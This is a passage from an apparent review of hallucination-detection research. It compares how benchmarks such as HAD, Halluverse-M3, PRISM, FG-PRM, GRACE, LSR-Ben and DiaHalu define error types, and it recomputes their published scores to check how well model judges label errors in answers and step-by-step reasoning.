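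Xu and colleagues give HAD-14B's macro F1 as 76.29 in their main table and 66.88 in their table of types. Both figures appeared in the 2025 preprint and remain in the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

The lower figure is the unweighted mean of the twelve F1 scores above. The higher one must come from a different set of results, because the accuracy figures also differ. Multiplying each label's recall by its number of items gives 1,714 correct labels out of 2,248, an accuracy of 76.25%, but the main table reports 83.05%.

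Precision gives a clue to the difference. Dividing a label's correct uses by its precision shows how often the model used it:

$$\text{times used} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{items}}{\text{precision}}$$

For factual inference errors, this gives 0.1667 × 54 / 0.6923, or 13 uses of the label. The totals for all twelve labels add up to 2,084, which is 164 fewer than the number of items. HAD-14B's output for the remaining items apparently counted as none of the twelve labels, perhaps because the scoring program failed to read it. The main table implies 153 more correct labels than the table of types, so recovering most of the missing outputs would close the gap.

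If that is what happened, some scores for single types are too low, and there is no way to tell which. The score for factual inference errors is the most doubtful because of another discrepancy. Xu and colleagues caption a confusion matrix (a table of correct labels against chosen ones) as HAD-14B's. But its entries give an accuracy of 79.72% and a balanced accuracy of 77.74%, the same scores that the preprint lists for HAD-8B, a smaller model trained on the same examples.

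In this matrix, the smaller model correctly labelled 45 of the 54 factual inference errors, while in the table of types HAD-14B got only nine right. A difference that large between two similar models is hard to believe. Their results on factual recall errors are much closer, with 25 and 21 correct out of 66. The evidence that recall errors are hard to recognise is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about inference errors is not.

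The matrix also shows how the smaller model mislabelled errors. It labelled 20 of the 66 factual recall errors as clean and another 20 as inference errors. It labelled 14 contradictions with the input as contradictions within the output, and nine missed requirements as the wrong type of task. Xu and colleagues write that both kinds of factual error were often labelled "no hallucination". The matrix supports this for recall errors, but only three inference errors were labelled clean.

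The confusion between recall and inference errors is understandable, since HAD separates them only by the number of facts involved. If a model writes that Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for the 1889 Olympics, a reader could count one wrong fact or several.

### Naming the type with the original in view

A detector can fail on HADTest because it lacks a fact or because it confuses two labels. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) largely removed the first cause by showing each model both the correct text and the altered one, so the model only had to name the type of change.

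The researchers took English answers to factual questions and summaries of dialogues and machine-translated them into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Native speakers checked the translations. GPT-4o then inserted one error of a randomly chosen type into each text. Two native speakers per language labelled the changes without seeing the intended type, and the researchers dropped edits that were ungrammatical or introduced no hallucination.

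The three types have formal definitions. Each statement consists of a relation *r*, the entities *e* that it connects, and optional attributes *a* such as dates and quantities:

$$p = \langle r;\ e_1, \dots, e_k;\ a \rangle$$

In an entity error, the altered statement keeps the relation and attributes of a statement in the original but has a different entity. In a relation error, the entities are the same but the relation or an attribute differs. In a sentence error, the new statement has no counterpart in the original.

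These error types have the same names as FAVA's but different definitions. Changing the tower's opening date from 1889 to 1887 is an entity error in FAVA but a relation error here, where a date counts as an attribute. Sentence errors contradict the evidence in FAVA, but here they add something new, which makes them closer to FAVA's invented and unverifiable claims.

All 14 models did best on entity errors, then relation errors, then sentence errors, in both tasks and all four languages. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, the highest scorer, in per cent. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the two annotators agreed beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

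| Language | Answers: entity | Answers: relation | Answers: sentence | Summaries: entity | Summaries: relation | Summaries: sentence | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.1 | 86.7 | 74.4 | 90.1 | 79.0 | 67.6 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 93.4 | 82.9 | 71.5 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 92.9 | 81.8 | 70.3 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 62.1 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 89.6 | 79.0 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 71.1 | 59.8 | 0.74 |

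Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that sentence errors are harder because they are fluent and not tied to a particular name or relation. That would explain why a reader might overlook one, but these models had the original beside the altered text and did not have to work out whether something had changed. They seem more likely to have confused the labels. If GPT-4o rewrote half a sentence, the result could reasonably count as either a changed relation or a new statement.

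Accuracy on one error type is the same as recall, so it doesn't measure how often a judge uses that label wrongly. A judge that answered "entity" whenever it was unsure would score well on entity errors and badly on the rest, which is the pattern in the table. Precision for each label would show whether this happened, but the published tables give only accuracy.

The differences between languages have at least two possible causes. Models may recognise errors less well in Hindi, and some of their apparent mistakes there may come from labels that another annotator would have changed. Annotators agreed less often in Hindi, and the languages rank in the same order by annotator agreement as by model performance.

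Abdaljalil and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have an advantage because it wrote the errors. The advantage is probably small, since GPT-4.1 came within three points of GPT-4o on every type in both tasks and all four languages. The published overall scores are less reliable than the scores by type. GPT-4o's three scores for English answers average 85.7, but its overall score is 88.6. Unequal numbers of each type cannot explain the difference, because no single set of weights fits both GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, whose overall score equals the simple average of its three scores.

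### PRISM: the type follows from the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, fixed the type in advance without inserting any errors. They collected 9,448 questions and exercises, each meant to test one way of failing, and had 24 models attempt them. If a model does badly on a task, the failure belongs to that task's category:

- Knowledge error: the model has learned something false or outdated. Tasks include questions about common misconceptions and about people who share a name.
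- Knowledge missing: the model has never learned the answer. Tasks include questions about invented things, private information and recent news.
- Reasoning error: the model has the facts but combines them wrongly. Tasks include mathematics, code and logic puzzles.
- Instruction-following error: the answer breaks an explicit rule about format, length or language.

The results show which failures models produce but don't measure which ones they recognise. A model might always keep to a word limit and still fail to notice when another model's answer exceeds it.

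For tasks with a fixed answer, the hallucination rate is the percentage the model got wrong. For open tasks, another model gives a score *s* from 0 to 5, and the rate is 100 − 20*s*. The table shows five of the 24 models, with rates in per cent. Developers have since released newer versions of most of them.

| Model | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
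| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.80 | 6.35 | 19.68 | 15.77 | 13.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.31 | 12.80 | 17.19 | 10.85 | 14.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.83 | 5.57 | 24.67 | 15.35 | 15.85 |
| GPT-4o | 19.36 | 8.90 | 29.72 | 16.78 | 18.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.53 | 14.04 | 54.50 | 23.36 | 29.36 |

Reasoning had the highest rate for 23 of the 24 models, but the rate depends on how hard the tasks are, and the reasoning tasks include problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result therefore doesn't show that bad reasoning is the most common hallucination in ordinary use. Comparing models within one column is safer than comparing columns.

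The categories also depend on the assumption that each task can go wrong in only one way. A forgotten formula in a mathematics task counts as a reasoning error, as it does under DiaHalu's rule. Some tasks are hard to place in any category. The reasoning category includes 642 summarisation tasks, and the instruction category includes 300 tasks called "math reasoning". If a summary scores 4 out of 5, the lost mark adds to the reasoning rate, whatever the reason for the deduction.

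One experiment suggests that the categories measure partly different things. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its failure rate in mathematics fell from 94.99% to 89.09%, but its rate of knowledge errors rose from 43.15% to 67.02% and that of instruction errors from 35.28% to 61.87%. The training may have damaged the model's other abilities, or it may have taught the model a style of answer that did not suit the other tasks.

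### Why success on inserted errors need not carry over

GPT-4o inserted the errors in both HAD-14B's training data and HADTest by the same process. The clean items are the original outputs, while each hallucinated item contains some of GPT-4o's wording, so a detector could get some answers right by detecting a change of style. It could also learn that a text has at most one error, although real answers often have more. Belikova and Rykov warn that, because of such artefacts, results on inserted errors may not transfer to natural ones.

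The results can depend on which model inserts the errors. Cho and colleagues had both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash insert errors into the same 202 financial conversations. For most error types, the judges' scores differed by no more than about 0.10 between the two sets. The difference was larger for irrelevance, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 on GPT-4o's errors and 0.68 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

The two models produced different kinds of irrelevant reply. GPT-4o's replies moved to another topic, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's used information from the same document that looked relevant but did not answer the question. If a visitor asks when the tower closes, a reply about when it opens could be harder to reject than one about restaurants. A score for "irrelevance" therefore depends partly on which kind the test contains.

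K-FinHallu also creates one type of hallucination, "false acceptance", by keeping a correct answer and replacing its supporting documents with similar ones that lack the information. The answer may still be true, but the model should have declined to give it. A detector that looks for odd wording would miss this error because the answer's wording is unchanged.

Even newer models had trouble classifying the inserted errors. GPT-5 detected hallucinations with an F1 of 0.823, but when Cho and colleagues asked it for the cause, it confused contradictory claims with unverifiable ones. Training helped a lot, as it did with HAD. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on errors that GPT-4o had inserted, reached 89.6% accuracy in sorting replies into faithful answers, hallucinations, and justified and unjustified refusals, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5 without such training.

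Xu and colleagues tested whether HAD's advantage held on datasets from other researchers. Four of the tests came from HaluEval, three with its inserted errors and one with ChatGPT's natural answers to general requests. They also tested HAD on FactCHD, which contains answers that conflict with facts, and FaithBench, which contains summaries that other models wrote.

| Test set | Measure | HAD-14B | GPT-4o | HAD-14B's lead |
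|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADTest | Accuracy | 89.10 | 63.08 | 26.02 |
| HaluEval, summaries | Accuracy | 81.36 | 71.43 | 9.93 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | Accuracy | 82.33 | 73.55 | 8.78 |
| HaluEval, question answering | Accuracy | 86.65 | 86.33 | 0.32 |
| HaluEval, general requests | Accuracy | 79.94 | 81.30 | −1.36 |
| FactCHD | F1 | 66.82 | 51.89 | 14.93 |
| FaithBench | Balanced accuracy | 51.85 | 56.29 | −4.44 |

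HAD-14B clearly learned something that applies beyond HADTest, since it beat GPT-4o on FactCHD and on all three HaluEval tasks with inserted errors. But its lead was smaller on every outside test than on HADTest, and it fell behind GPT-4o on HaluEval's general requests and on FaithBench. GPT-4o's prompts may explain part of this difference, since those for the outside tests followed the original papers and may have suited GPT-4o better.

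HAD-14B's accuracy of 79.94% on general requests is a weaker result than it seems. In the full set, 977 of the 5,000 answers contain a hallucination, so a judge that always answered "no hallucination" would be right 80.46% of the time. If Xu and colleagues used the full set, HAD-14B did slightly worse than that. They report that the variety of tasks and the use of real model answers led to more false alarms. On FaithBench, HAD-14B's balanced accuracy was 51.85%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

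All of these outside tests measured only detection. The only evidence that HAD-14B can name eleven types comes from HADTest, whose errors and labels came from the same process as the model's training examples.

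## Errors in step-by-step reasoning

When a language model solves a problem in steps, each step can use the results of earlier ones. A label for the whole solution, such as "hallucinated" or DiaHalu's "reasoning error", doesn't show which step went wrong or whether the later steps are sound. Several research groups therefore label each step separately.

### One mistake, several false results

Suppose an adult ticket for the Eiffel Tower costs €20 and a child ticket costs half as much. A family buys two adult and three child tickets with a €100 note, and a model works out the change:

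| Step | Is the step valid? | Is the result true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A child ticket costs half of €20, which is €12. | no | no |
| 2. Three child tickets cost 3 × €12 = €36. | yes | no |
| 3. Two adult tickets cost 2 × €20 = €40. | yes | yes |
| 4. Together they cost €36 + €40 = €76. | yes | no |
| 5. The change is €100 − €76 = €24. | yes | no |

The only mistake is in step 1, but it makes three later results false. If the model also made a mistake in step 4 and wrote €36 + €40 = €70, the two mistakes would cancel out and step 5 would give the right change, €30. Someone who checked only the final answer would accept this solution, although it contains one more mistake than the original.

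Solutions with faulty steps often still reach the right answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examined solutions to questions that came with reference passages. Of the solutions with at least one step that the passages did not support, 49.5% reached the right answer. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a solution includes an invented test result and relies on it in two later steps, but still names the correct tumour.

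Researchers also have to decide how to label valid steps that use a false result, such as steps 2, 4 and 5. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks judges only for the earliest wrong step, because it is often unclear whether a later step that relies on it is itself wrong. Zheng and colleagues label every step, so one mistake can count several times if later steps rely on it. A judge that flagged only step 1 of the original ticket solution would have a recall of 100% if only the first error counted, but 25% if every false result did.

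### How FG-PRM scores steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually with the estimated probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. Developers use both kinds of model to choose between solutions to the same problem and to train other models.

To train a process reward model, researchers label each step *i* as correct (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0) and adjust the model so that its scores *r* make this loss as small as possible:

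$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \right]$$

Confident mistakes cost the most. Giving a wrong step a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while giving it 0.6 adds 0.92.

These scores show where an error is but not what kind it is. Li, Luo and Du (2024) therefore trained six process reward models, one for each type of error in the table below. Their paper, *FG-PRM*, appeared in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and is the source of the examples.

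| FG-PRM type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | The step conflicts with information from the user | The user gave away two apples, but the step says three |
| Logical inconsistency | The step conflicts with an earlier step | The model says that a week has seven days, then multiplies 24 hours by six |
| Instruction inconsistency | The step ignores an explicit instruction | Asked for a fraction, the model answers 0.25 |
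| Calculation error | The step contains a wrong calculation | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 |
| Factual inconsistency | The step contradicts a known fact | The capital of Australia is Sydney |
| Fabrication | The step contains a claim that nobody can verify | Atlantis has about 1.2 million inhabitants |

Li and colleagues started from the older division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations and refined the types with the help of five language researchers in a trial annotation. They class the first three types as intrinsic, because these can be identified from the user's input or the earlier steps, and the last three as extrinsic.

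The training data was built from correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set. Llama 3 70B first checked whether a step was suitable for a given type of error, because a step that is only arithmetic leaves little room for a factual error. If so, it wrote a version of the step with that error. This produced 12,000 examples for each problem set, spread evenly over the six types.

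Each of the six models reads the question and the solution, with a marker after every step, and gives a score at each marker. The five-step ticket solution would therefore get 30 scores. FG-PRM combines them by adding their logarithms:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{6} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log R_t(x, y_i)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a solution with *L* steps, and *R*ₜ is the score from the model for type *t*. Li and colleagues define this score as the probability that the step contains that type of error, but the formula only makes sense if a high score means the step is free of it, which is how their worked example uses the scores.

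They argue that a correct step scores close to 1 and so adds almost nothing to the sum of log scores, which should make the total independent of the solution's length. That holds only if the scores are very close to 1. Suppose all six models give every correct step 0.9. A correct eight-step solution then totals −5.06. A four-step solution with one wrong step totals −5.08 if one model gives that step 0.07 and every other score is 0.9, so the ranking would barely distinguish the two solutions.

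### How well FG-PRM recognises each type

Li and colleagues compared FG-PRM with ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on inserted errors. The F1 scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are calculated from the precision and recall they published.

| Type | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | FG-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 42.1 | 46.5 | 48.9 |
| Logical inconsistency | 53.8 | 39.8 | 55.2 |
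| Instruction inconsistency | 45.5 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Calculation error | 47.5 | 28.5 | 47.0 |
| Factual inconsistency | 44.2 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Fabrication | 90.5 | 97.1 | 61.1 |

FG-PRM did best on the three types that a judge can check against the question and the earlier steps. Li and colleagues report that it also did best on calculation errors, but the precision and recall they give put it level with ChatGPT. Their F1 of 39.8 for FG-PRM on these errors can't be right, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, which were 41.3 and 54.6.

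The FG-PRM paper attributes the general models' success at detecting fabrications to their greater factual knowledge. But detecting factual inconsistencies also requires such knowledge, and on those ChatGPT was only slightly ahead of FG-PRM and Claude was behind it. A more likely reason is that the fabrications were easy to spot. The instructions for writing them suggested inventions such as an 1875 "Grand Treaty of Lisbon", which would stand out in a mathematical solution.

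Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested natural errors in ChatGPT's solutions, using 50 annotated solutions for each type.

In one example from the FG-PRM paper, a model has to find the surface area of a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11, which is 334. In step 6, the model calculates 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70 and reaches a total of 338. Step 7 rewrites the sum with the wrong numbers, and step 8 gives the correct answer, 334, which does not follow from either step. FG-PRM correctly flagged step 7 as a logical inconsistency, with a score of 0.07, but missed the faulty multiplication in step 6, which it scored 0.87.

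### Choosing between solutions

Li and colleagues also used the scores to choose answers. Llama 3 70B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and each method in the table picked one answer. All the methods except the vote used a further-trained version of LongFormer, a small language model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 88 | 48 |
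| Six outcome reward models, one per type | 89 | 53 |
| One process reward model, trained on right and wrong | 89 | 54 |
| One process reward model, trained on the six types | 90 | 54 |
| FG-PRM: six process reward models, one per type | 94 | 57 |

FG-PRM gained six points on GSM8K and nine on MATH over taking the most frequent answer. A version based on Llama 3 8B scored 93 on GSM8K and 58 on MATH. However, training a single model to recognise the six types was hardly better than training it to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. Using a separate model for each type did improve results, but only when those models scored individual steps. Li and colleagues think the single model did worse because most steps contain no error, so it learned to answer "no error" too often.

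Each test set seems to have contained only 100 problems, so the three-point lead on MATH is about three problems. The small number of problems also limits what can be concluded from the test that left out one model at a time. Leaving out the calculation model lowered scores the most, by four points on GSM8K and five on MATH, while leaving out the instruction model lowered them by one and two.

Larger tests on medical questions gave less encouraging results. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on clinical reasoning and used it to choose between 64 solutions to each of several thousand questions. In five of six comparisons, picking the highest-scoring solution was less accurate than taking the most frequent answer. Using the scores to weight the votes improved accuracy, but by only 0.24 to 1.10 points. Zheng and colleagues scored each solution by its worst step instead of adding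 the logarithms of its step scores, which may account for part of the difference from FG-PRM.

### GRACE: categories from observed errors

Pham and colleagues collected errors and then made categories from them. Ten models wrote about 160,000 solutions to questions from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA require combining facts from several passages, while LogiQA and ReClor contain logic questions from examinations. Pham and colleagues call a step unfaithful if the supplied passages neither state its claims nor logically imply them.

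They built the categories in four stages:

1. Qwen3.5 27B criticised a sample of the solutions step by step, without a list of categories. It described each error in its own words and flagged over 30,000 steps.
2. The researchers turned each description into a sentence embedding, and a clustering program grouped similar ones. It formed 138 clusters and left 14% of the descriptions ungrouped.
3. Qwen3.5 27B named the clusters.
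4. The researchers merged clusters that shared the same underlying error, which gave eight types on two tracks.

The grounding track covers misuse of evidence, and the inference track covers faulty inference. The examples come from the models' solutions.

| Track | Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Groundedness violation | No passage supports the claim | A film director died in Rome, because the only embassy in the passages is there |
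| Grounding | Contradiction | The claim opposes an explicit statement | The Russians won at Borodino (the passage says the French did) |
| Grounding | Confusion | The step attaches information to the wrong thing | The Dutch term "hogeschool" is used in Finland |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | The step overlooks information or loses track of changes | The passages do not say when a building dates from (one does) |
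| Inference | Reversed reasoning | The step inverts a condition or a cause | "A group must be united to have influence" becomes "inability to unite is necessary" |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | The step mistakes what the passage argues | Napoleon belonged to the alliance that fought him |
| Inference | Rule violation | The step breaks a stated condition | Berto goes to Canada, which the passage rules out |
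| Inference | Overreaching claim | The conclusion is stronger than the premises | "Almost all advances" becomes "every advance" |

Pham and colleagues built the test set from 437 solutions with 2,044 steps on which three model judges had disagreed. Pairs of people then labelled every step. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the type of error.

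The tested models received the passages, the question, all the steps and the four definitions for the relevant track. The scores below are F1 for detecting unfaithful steps and macro F1 for naming their type, each averaged over the track's two datasets. The last row shows the F1 from flagging every step as unfaithful, assuming that unfaithful steps are the positive class.

| Model | Grounding: detection | Grounding: type | Inference: detection | Inference: type |
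|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 63.2 | 75.6 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6 | 65.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8 | 43.3 | 61.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3 | 58.9 | 77.7 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 79.3 | 56.1 | 72.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.7 | 64.4 | 74.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.9 | 42.8 | 51.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.2 | 35.1 | 40.0 | 19.3 |
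| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 24.6 | 37.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on GRACE | 77.3 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on GRACE | 74.3 | 68.1 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on GRACE | 77.4 | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Flagging every step | 63.4 | – | 46.3 | – |

Every model was better at detecting a bad step than at classifying the error. Most had higher detection scores on the grounding track than on the inference track, but errors are also more common in the grounding track, which raises F1. The type scores are better evidence that faulty inferences are harder to classify. GPT-5.4's type score was almost ten points lower on inference than on grounding, and Qwen3.5 35B's was 18 points lower, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on inference.

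The two Qwen3.5 models were among the three judges whose disagreements determined the test set, so the test may understate their ability. Pham and colleagues publish no separate scores for the eight types, so readers cannot tell which types the models confused.

Training on labelled examples mostly helped small models name the type of hallucination. After training, Qwen3 4B scored higher than GPT-5.4 at naming the type on both tracks, but it was still worse at detection.

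Step labels can also improve the models that write the solutions. When Pham and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with rewards only for correct answers, its answers improved, but its average share of faithful steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they added a reward for faithful steps, that share rose to 74.6% and the answers improved further.

### Categories planned in advance or found in the data

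Categories chosen in advance, such as FG-PRM's, suit tests with inserted errors, but they don't show which errors are common. Fabrications make up a sixth of FG-PRM's inserted errors, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that fabrications are less frequent than calculation errors in mathematics.

GRACE's categories come from errors that models actually made, so they are a better guide to what a judge will encounter. However, the clustering left many decisions to the researchers. Some clusters reflected the subject of the passage, such as family relationships or geography, and the researchers had to decide which of them involved the same mistake.

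Clustering worked worst for faulty inferences. Qwen3.5 27B tended to describe them all simply as conclusions that did not follow, so the program put nearly 11,000 of them into one cluster. To divide it, Pham and colleagues ran a second analysis with a prompt about the logical structure of each error. They merged the resulting 53 groups into the four inference types.

The boundary between the tracks also depends partly on the dataset. Pham and colleagues report that at least 97% of the errors in each dataset fall on one track. But they classed a cluster of about 1,500 steps named "Invalid Logical Leaps" as groundedness violations, which are misuses of evidence. The claim about the director's death is a faulty inference too. A judge is given the track, so the test does not require it to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

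Pham and colleagues repeated the whole process with Gemma 4 31B as the critic and arrived at the same eight types. This suggests the types don't depend on one model's wording, although people again did the final merging. The frequencies were less stable. When they sorted Gemma's criticisms into the original clusters, reversed reasoning made up 13.3% of inference errors, compared with 25.7% for Qwen.

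*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a mixed approach. It starts with broad categories from earlier work, such as misunderstanding the problem and faulty algebra, and divides them into 21 classes by grouping similar errors from real solutions. This seems a sensible compromise, since the broad categories can still be compared with those in other studies and the finer ones reflect the errors models make.

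### What a judge needs to check a step

Whether a judge can recognise an error depends partly on what it has to consult.

| What the judge needs | FG-PRM types | GRACE types |
|---|---|---|
| The question, any supplied passages and the earlier steps | Context, logical and instruction inconsistency | All eight |
| A calculation | Calculation error | None |
| Outside facts | Factual inconsistency, fabrication | None |

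A judge needs only the text to check claims in GRACE, because Pham and colleagues avoided tasks with complex arithmetic and made the supplied passages the sole authority. It can establish that a claim is unsupported by reading those passages, whereas it would have to search the web to do the same for FAVA's invented claims. The reading can still be demanding, since the passages on the grounding track have a median length of 1,562 words.

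LSR-Ben allows all three rows to be compared using models from 2026. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, about half of them with an error. At least two of three annotators had to agree on the first wrong step and its type. The judges had to find that step but did not have to name its type. Sun and colleagues report how often each judge missed the step and how often it flagged an earlier one. The percentages shown here are for the remaining cases, in which the judge picked exactly the right step.

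| Judge | Contradicts the problem | Wrong outside knowledge | Faulty logic | Wrong calculation | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 49.3 | 46.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.2 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 25.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 39.5 | 22.3 | 40.2 |

Three of the four judges did best on contradictions of the problem, which they could check from the text. The fourth, GPT-5.5, did equally well on contradictions and errors of outside knowledge. All four found faulty logic harder to locate than contradictions, even though it can also be checked from the text. Noticing that a name has changed is easier than working out whether a conclusion follows.

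GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 did much worse on calculation errors than on anything else, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did not. The two models may have struggled partly because Sun and colleagues switched off the judges' extended reasoning, which left them little chance to redo a calculation. The subject may also have contributed, since more than half of the calculation errors came from chemistry problems.

GPT-5.5 missed 16.5% of the logical errors, the lowest rate of the four models, but in another 44.0% of cases it flagged an earlier, correct step. Its low miss rate therefore comes more from flagging steps readily than from finding the error.

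Results on mathematics alone would have overstated the judges' ability. Sun and colleagues also scored the judges by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. By this measure, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.4 on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions, but averaged 63.8 on LSR-Ben's science and logic problems.

Tools can help a judge detect errors that it cannot find by reading alone. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes a test on data analysis, where code may run without an error message and still produce a wrong result. A Qwen3 judge identified correct steps more accurately when it could run code itself.

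Missing steps differ from other errors because the text may contain nothing false. Noticing that a treatment plan lacks an allergy check requires knowing that the check belongs there. Zheng and colleagues inserted 14 types of error into medical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the results. Their trained judge model, based on Qwen3 8B, found 97.5% of the steps with altered quantities, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. The 68.8% includes a gain of about 20 points from training on examples with missing safety checks.

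## What examples, written reasoning and retrieved evidence change

A developer can change how a judge recognises hallucinations without retraining it, by adding a worked example to the prompt, asking the judge to reason before it answers, or supplying passages from an outside source. Each of these can make some types of hallucination easier to recognise and others harder, sometimes with little effect on the average.

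### One example in DiaHalu

In the last version of their DiaHalu paper, Chen and colleagues added a one-shot test, which gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and ChatGPT-3.5 the zero-shot prompt plus one sample. None of the other studies described so far compares zero-shot and one-shot scores label by label, so the direct evidence comes from a single test of three old models. The table shows zero-shot and then one-shot F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

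| Label | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 29.38 → 31.34 (+1.96) | 18.97 → 19.74 (+0.77) | 1.16 → 1.18 (+0.02) |
| Incoherence | 25.00 → 21.95 (−3.05) | 30.49 → 32.53 (+2.04) | 4.26 → 4.35 (+0.09) |
| Irrelevance | 5.71 → 5.41 (−0.30) | 11.36 → 11.49 (+0.13) | 0.00 → 0.00 (0.00) |
| Overreliance | 4.65 → 8.33 (+3.68) | 4.76 → 4.65 (−0.11) | 0.00 → 6.45 (+6.45) |
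| Reasoning error | 55.66 → 60.00 (+4.34) | 45.41 → 46.24 (+0.83) | 9.66 → 10.96 (+1.30) |
| All (micro F1) | 32.30 → 34.11 (+1.81) | 26.72 → 27.96 (+1.24) | 3.93 → 4.64 (+0.71) |

Of the 15 scores for single labels, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed at zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the example helped with most labels, and attribute GPT-4's drop on incoherence to noise from the sample.

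Most of these changes involve very few dialogues. The scores can be turned back into counts, as with the zero-shot results. The annotators' labels stay the same, so a change in the denominator of F1 shows how much more or less often the judge used a label. For reasoning errors, GPT-4's two scores fit these counts:

$$\text{zero-shot: } \frac{2 \times 59}{212} = 0.5566 \qquad \text{one-shot: } \frac{2 \times 69}{230} = 0.6000$$

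GPT-4 would then have used the label 18 more times and been right 10 more times. The same method gives counts for its other labels.

| Label | Correct, zero-shot | Correct, one-shot | Change in times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 31 | 34 | +6 |
| Incoherence | 22 | 18 | −12 |
| Irrelevance | 2 | 2 | +4 |
| Overreliance | 1 | 2 | +5 |
| Reasoning error | 59 | 69 | +18 |
| All | 115 | 125 | +21 |

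Both of GPT-4's overall scores can be reproduced from these counts, and the example does not seem to have made its labels more accurate. GPT-4 gave 236 labels without the example and 257 with it, while the share of correct labels went from 48.7% to 48.6%. That share rose from 40.4% to 41.4% for Gemini and fell from 30.3% to 29.3% for ChatGPT. Each judge very probably labelled only the dialogues it had already flagged, so the higher scores seem to come mainly from flagging more dialogues. Gemini's counts give an overall one-shot score of 27.69, so the published 27.96 may have two digits swapped.

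The largest change in the first table, ChatGPT's rise from 0 to 6.45 on overreliance, could come from a single correct answer, and Gemini's drop on the same label could come from one extra false alarm.

GPT-4's drop on incoherence could also be due to chance. If the only changes were four dialogues that it labelled correctly without the example and wrongly with it, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The ten extra reasoning errors are stronger evidence if GPT-4 gained ten and lost none. If it gained 20 and lost ten, a gap that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The published totals do not show how many dialogues changed in each direction.

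### Format, boundaries and imitation

An example can affect a judge in at least three ways. It can show what form the answer should take, clarify the boundary between two labels, or make the judge more likely to repeat the example's label.

The first effect matters most for weak models. In their main detection test, Chen and colleagues gave one example to LLaMA 30B and Vicuna 33B, two open models from 2023, because these models followed instructions poorly and produced disorderly output. A scoring program may mark a correct judgement as wrong if it cannot read the answer. GPT-4 had little to gain from an example, since it flagged 238 dialogues zero-shot and apparently gave a readable label for 236 of them.

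In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fixed the answer format without using an example. They wrote the answer themselves up to the verdict, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted verdicts. If researchers tested one-shot prompts this way, any remaining effect of the example would have to come from its content.

An example can also show which label to use when the definitions allow more than one. In the exchange described earlier, a user asks which bus goes to the Eiffel Tower now that it has moved to Lyon, and the model suggests the number 12. A judge could call the reply non-factual or overreliant. If the prompt includes this exchange labelled "overreliance", the judge can infer that this label takes precedence when the false statement comes from the user.

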